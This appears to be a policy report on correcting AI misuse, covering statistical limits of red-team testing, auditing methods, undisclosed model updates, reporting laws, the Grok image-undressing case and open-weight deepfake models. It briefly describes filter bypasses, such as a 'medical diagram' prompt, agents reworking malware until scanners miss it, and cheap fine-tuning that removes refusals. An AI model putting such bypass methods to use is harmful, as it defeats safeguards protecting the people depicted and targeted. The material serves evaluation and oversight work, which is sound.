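A developer can check whether misuse has moved by tracking the groups it has banned. For example, it could record how many of the groups banned in March return within six months, how quickly they return, and whether any turn up elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of Stop News, a Russian influence operation that the company had first exposed in October 2024. The operators used ChatGPT mostly for text. They made far fewer images with it than before, but they also had it write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. Counting only images would have made the first ban look successful. The operation's audience is a better measure of harm, and it was small, with 172 followers on the main X account.

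Developers can count only the returning users they recognise, so the share of banned users who return is probably higher than the measured figure. They can also mistake a large number of bans for progress. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a reseller network that had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Thousands of bans might barely reduce such a network's traffic.

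### Checking what legitimate users lost

A filter that blocks everything would pass every test of whether it stops misuse. The developer therefore needs to run a fixed set of harmless requests, including difficult ones from nurses and security testers, before and after each fix. It should also have people read a random sample of what the new filter blocks in real use.

Appeals can give a rough warning of wrongful bans. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and reversed about 1,700, or 3%. If the share reversed jumped to 15% in the month after a new classifier went live, the classifier would be the most likely cause.

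### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers attack a corrected model 3,000 times and never get through. If each attempt had a chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts were independent, the probability of this result would be:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

When the success rate *p* is 0.1%, the probability of a clean result is about 5%. At any higher rate, a clean result is even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same bound.

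| Tests with no success | 95% upper bound | Successes this allows per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If none of 3,000 test attempts gets past a correction, the true success rate may be very low or even zero, but the tests can't rule out about 1,000 successes in a million attempts. That rate may be acceptable for spam, but it plainly isn't for instructions on making a nerve agent.

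The bound also requires 3,000 independent tests. If the testers ran 30 prompts 100 times each, they learned a lot about those 30 prompts but little about how the model responds to other prompts.

The calculation fails if the tests don't resemble real attempts. Suppose every test was in English, but 2% of real attempts are in Yoruba and half of those succeed. The real success rate is then at least 1%, ten times the calculated upper bound, and running another 3,000 tests in English wouldn't reveal the problem.

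The bound also fails when attackers adapt, because it applies only to the earlier mix of attempts. Someone with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. They can then reuse the prompt that worked or post it online, and it may work nearly every time for anyone who copies it.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from a clean result if they measure how close each prompt came to working. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability *p* that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, even when the model almost always refused. They turned each probability into a score:

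score = −log(−log *p*)

They then took the ten highest scores and plotted them against the logarithm of how rare each score was. The points lay close to a straight line, which they extended to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

This method still assumes that test prompts resemble real ones and that attackers don't adapt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial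 settings, a password game and a maze with rare traps, but real misuse is much more varied.

### Checking again and again

Because attackers adapt, a developer has to keep testing after the fix, but repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a conventional statistical test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If staff run it every week on a model that hasn't become any worse, they have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

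Newer methods avoid this by treating a test as a series of bets. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes a game that is fair if the starting assumption is true, so large winnings are evidence against that assumption.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, apply this to AI. Suppose a model is supposed to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests in every sizeable group, such as requests in one language. An auditor suspects that it refuses only 80% in some group, and starts with an imaginary dollar:

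- each time the model complies, the auditor's money grows fourfold (20% ÷ 5%);
- each time it refuses, the money shrinks to 0.84 of what it was (80% ÷ 95%);
- if the money reaches $20, the auditor declares that the model has failed.

Three harmful answers in nine tests would bring the total to about $22.80. If the model meets the standard, the chance of the total ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor looks at the results or what they test next.

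Passing a model is harder than failing it. The auditor first has to run an agreed number of tests. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can recognise a pass before then with a probability higher than its false-alarm rate. Even after all the tests, a pass shows only that the auditor's search method found no failing group. In their simulations, weak auditors often passed models with a serious flaw.

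Their procedure sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 tests. But the experiments tested for weaknesses affecting at least 5% of inputs, so they provide little evidence about misuse that occurs once in a million requests. The method seems better suited to checking whether a fix works across languages or subjects.

Real data can also violate the assumptions behind such guarantees. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that a related kind of alarm went off in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tested. It recommends publishing how often an alarm goes off on clean data, which would be sensible for misuse alarms too.

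### Silent updates

Comparing test results from before and after a fix makes sense only if the tester knows which system they tested each time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users experience but is not publicly disclosed. The company may leave the model's parameters the same and change a filter, the system prompt or the rule for choosing which model answers a request.

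Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They asked 29 questions about topics such as version names, records of changes and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 (44.4%), and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

| What outsiders could find | Providers, out of nine |
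|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| A public record of changes | 8 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of a fixed version that customers can select | 5 |
| Notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way to match the model being served to its evaluation | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 |
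| Terms that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |

Most providers publish a lot about safety, but none lets an outsider confirm that the model it serves today is the one in the published evaluation. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-main" but doesn't match that name to any of the dated versions customers can select. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Anthropic came closest by naming the version it had evaluated, but outsiders still couldn't verify that it was serving that version.

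The study also covers seven companies that host models on their own servers for customers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. Six met three of four transparency criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. A host can change how a model behaves, as Azure does by adding a content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks. The numerical precision at which a host runs a model can also affect the answers, but only Together AI disclosed it for each model. Replicate gives each deployed version a fingerprint computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that nothing has changed. This suggests the other companies could offer more proof than they do.

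Contract terms may discourage outsiders from running their own checks. Cohere's terms outright forbid benchmarking (comparative testing). The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services to build competing products, and a cautious tester might read this as covering benchmarks. Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour for testing in the public interest.

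One person scored all the companies. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but didn't score them independently, so another rater might have judged borderline cases differently. The scores are based only on public documents and ordinary access to the services. A company with excellent but unpublished internal records would therefore score badly, and a low score isn't evidence that a company changed anything in secret.

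### When a change should trigger disclosure

Rules such as the EU's AI Act refer to "substantial" changes without clearly defining most of them. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

| Trigger | Example | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model gains a dangerous ability, or refuses far fewer requests in a fixed safety test | Evaluate the system again in full |
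| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set limit | Update its documentation |
| Component | The company changes a filter, system prompt, tool or routing rule | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would cover most of the quick corrections that companies make after misuse. Abraham and Bucknall offer numerical limits only as illustrations and leave open who should set them. They also warn that companies may tune their systems to the fixed tests while behaviour changes in ways the tests don't measure. Rotating the tests or keeping some secret would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

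### How much to reveal about a fix

Some offenders read what companies and researchers publish. One scam network that OpenAI banned had removed long dashes from its text after months of online discussion about them as a sign of AI writing. Stop News cut back sharply on AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta exposed it. A detailed account of a new filter could show attackers what to avoid.

Automation makes this more worrying. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software, then rebuilt the software until the products no longer detected it. Someone could use the same method against a model's filter, and a description of the filter's rules would give them a head start.

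Software companies face a similar danger when they publish a repair, because attackers race to exploit machines that haven't installed it. Disclosure should be less risky for a hosted model, because a fix usually reaches every user of that service at once. But another host may still be running an older version. AWS Bedrock, for example, listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own service. Competitors' models may share the weakness, so a developer should warn those competitors and its own model's hosts before it tells the public.

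Developers gain little by keeping a fix entirely secret. Attackers soon notice that their prompts have stopped working, while a hospital whose software suddenly refuses questions about overdoses may spend days looking for a fault in its own systems. Disclosure also helps other investigators. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation, OpenAI discovered that it had banned the actor behind it the year before, and credited Anthropic's detailed report for the connection.

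In most cases a developer could safely announce the date of a fix, the products and versions it covers, the kind of misuse it addresses and its likely effect on legitimate users. It could later add the number of tests, how it chose them, and how many attacks and harmless requests got through. It should share working prompts and the exact score at which a filter blocks a request only with vetted auditors. If announcing the fix would point attackers to an open weakness, the developer could use the reporting period in the component trigger to finish the repair before the announcement.

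## What regulators can require, and the Grok image-editing case

Developers mostly choose what to tell the public about a fix, but several laws now require them to tell the authorities about the harm behind it. Fewer laws let a regulator order a fix. Most of these powers are new, so there is little evidence of how well they work. The best test so far is the misuse of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress real people in photographs, because authorities in several countries acted within a few weeks.

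### Who must report, and how soon

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest reporting duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to this group unless its developer can show that it shouldn't. Article 55 (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*) requires these developers to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

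The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a companion to the copyright chapter, turns this into a number of days. The deadline depends on the harm, and the count starts when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
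| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The chapter also commits signatories to monitoring their models after release, for example by collecting users' feedback, running bounties and giving independent evaluators free access. The deadlines are of little use without this monitoring, because a developer that doesn't look for misuse may not learn about an incident until a newspaper reports it.

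Developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, but signing it doesn't prove that they do. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity.

The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to sort job applications. Providers must follow a plan for monitoring the system after release and must normally report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. The July amendments postponed these duties, as the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The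 Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, which could leave providers in the first group only three months to act on it.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws concern frontier models, which SB 53 defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold.

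| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services. The 24-hour warning goes to a suitable authority, such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | New York State, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

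New York's deadline is much shorter, but both laws target disasters. SB 53 covers deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A fraud that cost pensioners $200 million would not qualify, though in the EU it might count as serious harm to property.

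None of these laws would clearly have required xAI to report that people were using Grok to make fake sexual images. The EU's 15-day reporting category comes closest, since such an image can seriously harm a person's mental health and infringe their rights. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter in July 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

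### What the European Commission can demand from a developer

The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into line. The Commission's online guide to the Act sets out how a case can develop, in *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*:

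1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information, and must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. The AI Office evaluates the model or appoints independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the programming interface or to the source code.
3. The Commission requests a correction. It can ask the developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

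The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office may talk to the developer first. If the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The procedure is designed for careful investigation rather than speed. The US order against Fable 5 was faster but came without detailed reasons. A developer in the EU could expect far more explanation, but the public might wait much longer for the fix.

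Deployers can also start a case through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which is open to businesses that have built an AI system on someone else's model. The complaint can't be anonymous. According to ai-act-law.eu, it must describe the facts, identify the rule the deployer thinks the developer broke, and explain why.

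Suppose a company sells an AI homework tutor and discovers that pupils can make the underlying model produce sexual stories about their classmates. It reports this to the developer, which does nothing. To complain under the Act, the company has to connect the failure to one of the developer's duties, such as supplying deployers with adequate information or, for the most advanced models, reducing systemic risks. A bad filter isn't sufficient grounds by itself. A small firm may also hesitate to report a supplier that could cut off its service.

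The pupils and their parents can instead use the AI Office's complaint tool, which lets anyone report a provider of an AI system that the Office supervises. People who work with such a provider can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

### The EU's ban on tools that undress people

The July amendments also created a ban that depends partly on whether a company corrects misuse. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer an AI system in the EU that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were among the countries that backed a ban because of Grok.

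A company breaks the ban if it offers a tool whose purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the ban if it offers a general tool whose design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and "to correct observed or reported misuse". Someone who uses a system to make the material also breaks the ban if they count as a deployer under the Act.

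The words about correction mean that a company also has to show it had adequate means of correcting misuse reported after release. Suppose a hypothetical image editor refused every harmful request its maker tested before release. In March, a user finds that asking for "a medical diagram" gets round the filter, and the trick spreads. Fifty victims complain, and the company does nothing until June. Its safeguards may have been adequate at release, but the company would struggle to argue that its means of correction were.

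AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had warned in April that a ban could go too far. AlgorithmWatch argued that companies with suitable safeguards should not be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their systems, and was especially concerned about open-source developers. The final wording partly addresses this concern, since a jailbreak that worked once for one expert is hardly a reproducible outcome, though one that works for everyone who copies it from a forum might be.

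The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The AI Office enforces the ban against companies that build a system on their own model, and against providers of AI built into very large online platforms. National authorities handle most other systems. If a national authority suspects a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

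Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended articles, which let the Office order access to a system, make a company keep its records, inspect premises and question staff. After giving the company its preliminary findings, the Office can order a correction by a set date. The company must describe what it has done, which the Office can then check. If the company still doesn't comply, the Office can add a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily turnover.

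For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the largest single fine would be €700 million, and the largest daily penalty would be about €1.4 million. At that daily rate, the total penalties would exceed the fine after about 17 months. A company that earned more than €1.4 million a day by leaving a feature on could still find delay worthwhile for a while, though it would also face the fine.

### Removing images that users have posted

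In the United States, the Take It Down Act covers the published image instead of the model. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement that the person didn't consent, and contact details. Victims can make a request without knowing which model made the image, whereas not knowing this is one of the main obstacles to complaining to a developer.

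The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty. Knowingly publishing such an image, whether real or AI-made, can also be a crime. The sentence is up to two years if the victim is an adult and can be longer if the victim is a child.

But the Act's definition of an intimate image covers only nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini is probably outside it. The duty to remove copies covers only identical ones, and someone can use a model to make a slightly different picture in seconds. A chatbot that shows an image only to the person who requested it is probably not a covered platform. The Act may also lead platforms to remove lawful images, because it protects a platform that removes one in good faith, while a platform that leaves up an image it should have removed may face a penalty.

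China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, go further by requiring providers to correct the model as well as remove its unlawful output. A provider that discovers such output must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, take it down, fix the problem by measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law, the provider must warn them or restrict or end their service, keep records and report the case. These rules protect victims of fraud and sexual images, but because Chinese law also forbids much political speech, they also require companies to censor their models' political output.

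### How many images Grok made

In late December 2025, people on X discovered that they could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it. Grok posted the result publicly, often directly beneath the original. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes users editing images of children to undress them, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes show them being physically hurt.

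xAI had bought X earlier that year, so one group of companies controlled the model, the accounts and the place where the images appeared. Few developers are in such a good position to find misuse and stop it. According to Vergnolle, however, internal documents put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

The New York Times estimated the scale, as did AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH):

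| Source | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 from around the new year | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| CCDH | A random sample of 20,000, from about 4.6 million over 11 days | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million |
| The New York Times | More than 4.4 million over nine days | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million |

The results differ mainly because the groups counted different things. The New York Times counted only women and chose a cautious estimate, while CCDH also counted men and children. The percentages don't measure how many images were illegal, since many showed people in swimwear or underwear. The lowest estimate is still more than 130 images a minute.

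Vergnolle also cites CCDH's research for a figure of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. "At least" is too strong, because the figure is an estimate based on about 100 images in CCDH's sample of 20,000. With so few images, sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,600. Mistakes about people's ages and differences between CCDH's definition and the law's could add to the uncertainty.

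### What X changed, and what testers found

X first treated the problem as user misconduct. At the start of January, its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). This approach left the feature unchanged and relied on X to identify offenders among millions of requests.

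Pressure built up over the next two weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What authorities did | What X did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, told X to explain itself by 9 January | |
| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok | |
| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline passed | X answered Ofcom, and limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers |
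| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation | X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing |
| 16 January | Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened an investigation | |

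The subscriber limit left gaps. The Verge found the same day that non-subscribers could still alter photographs with the edit button on X and through Grok's own website and app. The British prime minister's office complained that X had simply turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. The limit may have deterred some people, because paying customers are easier to identify than anonymous ones, but it didn't stop Grok from complying with requests for such images.

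The measures of 14 January applied to paying subscribers too. X also said it would block requests for pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever such pictures are illegal. This block works only if X knows where the user is and what the local law forbids, and a VPN can hide the user's location.

AI Forensics found that revealing images became much rarer on the Grok account but not on Grok's own site and app. Reuters journalists could still get sexualised pictures of themselves after X announced its measures.

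In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited findings reported by Reuters that Grok was still making sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article doesn't date the tests, which may be the ones from January.

The countries that had blocked Grok soon restored access. The Philippines, which had joined Indonesia and Malaysia in mid-January, did so within about a week. Malaysia followed on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the companies had told officials about their new safeguards. At around that time, Reuters journalists testing Grok elsewhere were still getting sexualised images from two-thirds of their requests. A government that blocks a model to get it fixed would do better to run such a test before lifting the block.

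### What Ofcom could and could not investigate

Ofcom acted early but had power over only part of the problem. The UK's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that an image a chatbot makes without searching the internet is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or other users can see it.

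Suppose a man in Leeds wants a fake picture of a colleague in her underwear. If he asks Grok for it in a reply on X, the picture appears publicly, and Ofcom can investigate whether X did enough to prevent it. If he uses Grok's own app and keeps the file, Ofcom can't investigate xAI for creating it. Ofcom could still consider whether xAI used proper age checks for pornography, but those checks wouldn't help the colleague. If he later posts the file on X, X's duty to remove illegal content applies.

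Other laws fill some of this gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. The investigation covers the app as well as X, and is looking at whether the companies processed personal data lawfully and built in suitable safeguards. Three days later, it became a crime in the UK to create such an image or ask for one, so the police could also pursue the man in Leeds.

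Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from it. Officials said they were willing to use that power but would have to meet a demanding legal test (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*). Ofcom has also pointed out that blocking a site like X would affect many people's freedom of expression.

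Ofcom decided to run its own tests of the service rather than rely on X's account of its fixes. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that researchers planned to run them in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. The results could be better evidence than the journalists' tests, because Ofcom can also demand the company's internal records and compare them with the results.

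### The investigations in December 2026

Neither of the two main European investigations had produced a decision by early December. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed its case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content to make progress more quickly. It had not yet issued a provisional finding, which X would be able to respond to before any final decision.

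Ofcom narrowed the case partly because X had already fixed a different fault. Investigators found that some users could see age-restricted pornography on X without proving they were adults. When they told X, it immediately changed its systems. Ofcom made no finding on whether X had broken its duties to children, and said it might return to the question.

The European Commission's case rests on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published assessed Grok, and argues that X was required to include it because each version of Grok was either part of X or a related system. If a platform can leave its chatbot out of these reports, the duty to assess risks does little to reveal misuse. One report also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material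 on X as a low risk, despite describing such material as a "highly adversarial area".

On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still treated the Commission's investigation as unresolved. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) shows that the corrective measures the Commission accepted from X in July concerned a separate €120 million fine from late 2025.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced provisional findings about scam advertisements more than two and a half years after the Commission opened its proceedings against Meta. At that pace, it would reach provisional findings about Grok in the second half of 2028. One case is a poor guide to timing, and the greater political urgency could speed up the Grok case, but X's fixes in January took days. The maximum fine in either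 case is 6% of worldwide turnover.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not fully enforced its existing rules. The criticism is fair for Grok on X. The new ban is more useful for Grok's own app, whose place under the DSA is less clear. Because xAI builds the app on its own model, the AI Office can supervise the app directly. The office can't use the ban to punish anything that happened in January, because the ban didn't yet apply.

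### Did the pressure cause the changes?

Official pressure came before both of X's main restrictions and probably contributed to them. X introduced the subscriber limit on the day Ofcom's deadline expired, a day after the Commission's order. It announced the broader restrictions on the day California opened an investigation, after Ofcom had opened its own and two countries had blocked Grok.

The order of events can't show which pressure mattered most, because so many came at once. Journalists were publishing new examples every day, and X may also have worried about advertisers and app stores. It may have had a commercial reason for limiting a popular feature to subscribers. The restrictions may also have taken effect before X announced them, since AI Forensics measured the low share of revealing images on 13 and 14 January.

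Comparing the two routes to Grok is more informative. The Grok account on X, where Ofcom had clear powers, improved sharply, but the separate app and website, where Ofcom lacked clear powers, remained more permissive. Legal pressure could explain this difference, but so could publicity, because anyone could see the images on X, while the app showed its images only to the person who asked for them.

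The clearest evidence that a regulator caused a correction comes from the age checks. Ofcom told X about a specific fault it had found, and X fixed it immediately. There was no public scandal about that fault that could also explain the fix. But the fix was easy and uncontroversial, and Ofcom says the fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok that had started the investigation. A company may be much slower to restrict a feature that it advertises.

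A regulator can ask for figures to check whether a company is keeping its commitments. In May, separately from the Grok case, X agreed to review users' reports of hate and terrorist content faster and to send Ofcom results every quarter. The first results, in October, showed that X had met the targets. Ofcom was still concerned about how X handled this content, because a company can review reports promptly and still make bad decisions. An agreement about Grok would need a target tied more directly to the harm, such as the share of a fixed set of abusive requests that the model refuses.

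### Who is to blame when a user writes the prompt?

The companies' main defence was that users were responsible. In mid-January Elon Musk, who controls both companies, said he knew of no instances of Grok generating naked images of children. He said Grok produced images only when users asked for them and refused illegal requests, and that xAI would immediately fix any flaw that an attacker exploited. He had earlier accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

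In Reuters' January tests, Grok complied with most requests, which does not fit the defence's account of the problem as a series of attacks on a system that normally refused. Users wrote the prompts, and many of them may have broken the law, but banning them would not have removed the cause, which was that Grok complied.

Regulators have mostly treated the user's offence and the company's duty as separate matters. Ofcom is deciding whether X assessed the risk, took proportionate steps to prevent illegal images and removed them quickly, not whether each person who asked Grok for an image committed a crime. X could fail in those duties even if the police prosecuted every user. Bonta likewise addressed the cease-and-desist letter to xAI and demanded that the company itself stop the creation and distribution of the images.

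The EU's new ban likewise requires safeguards that take account of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". After January 2026, a company that sells an image editor can't easily claim that it didn't foresee people using it to undress others. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the members who negotiated the law, as saying that such tools "impact real people, overwhelmingly women".

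The censorship objection is weaker for a fake sexual image of a private person than for most of what regulators restrict online, but it has some force in borderline cases. For example, a cartoonist might want to show a president in swimming trunks. X's January restriction would probably block that picture, but the EU ban probably wouldn't, because trunks cover the intimate parts. For the same reason, the ban may still allow many of the images that prompted it, in which strangers had put women into bikinis without asking them.

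## Models whose weights anyone can download

Most corrections stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. Suppose a firm releases an image model that runs on a good gaming computer, and three months later schoolboys are using it to turn photographs of their classmates into fake nudes.

The firm has no logs of this, because the boys run the model on their own machines. It learns of the misuse only if a victim, a teacher or a journalist works out which model made the pictures. It can't ban the boys, because they have no accounts with it. If it supplied a separate filter for nude images, they can delete the filter. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It can also take the old version off its website, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them.

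OpenAI could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

A trained refusal is harder to remove than a filter, but further training can undo it cheaply. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or motive to do this. But one skilled person can upload the altered model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

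### Models made to imitate real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured the spread of downloadable models altered to produce pictures of a particular real person. Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an existing image model a new face or style. According to online guides, someone can make one in about 15 minutes with 20 photographs and a powerful graphics card.

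In the first of the study's three parts, the researchers collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. They found 34,439, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed just one.

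In the second part, they labelled 15,349 models by hand, leaving out those with few downloads. All the labelled models belonged to the Stable Diffusion and Flux families of open-weight image models. Some were on Civitai and others on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of all kinds.

| Family and site | Models labelled | Made to imitate a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion on Civitai | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
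| Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) |
| Flux on Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |
| Flux on Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 (14%) |

About 96% of the models that imitated real people imitated women.

The third part compared the sites' rules with what they hosted. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them, so a creator could upload such a model and advertise it with pictures of clothed people.

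For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images, so they inferred each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but creators had good reason to avoid the second tag. Download figures are also a rough guide to harm, since one person may download a model and never use it, while another may make thousands of pictures with it. The study didn't cover anything people shared privately.

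Civitai was able to enforce its rules, but it was stricter about protecting children than adults. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site built to make realistic pictures of children. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) examined 4,847 public requests in which Civitai users offered payment for models or images. They found 323 requests for deepfakes of real people, some of them explicit despite the site's rules.

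### The Civitai ban and the copies that survived it

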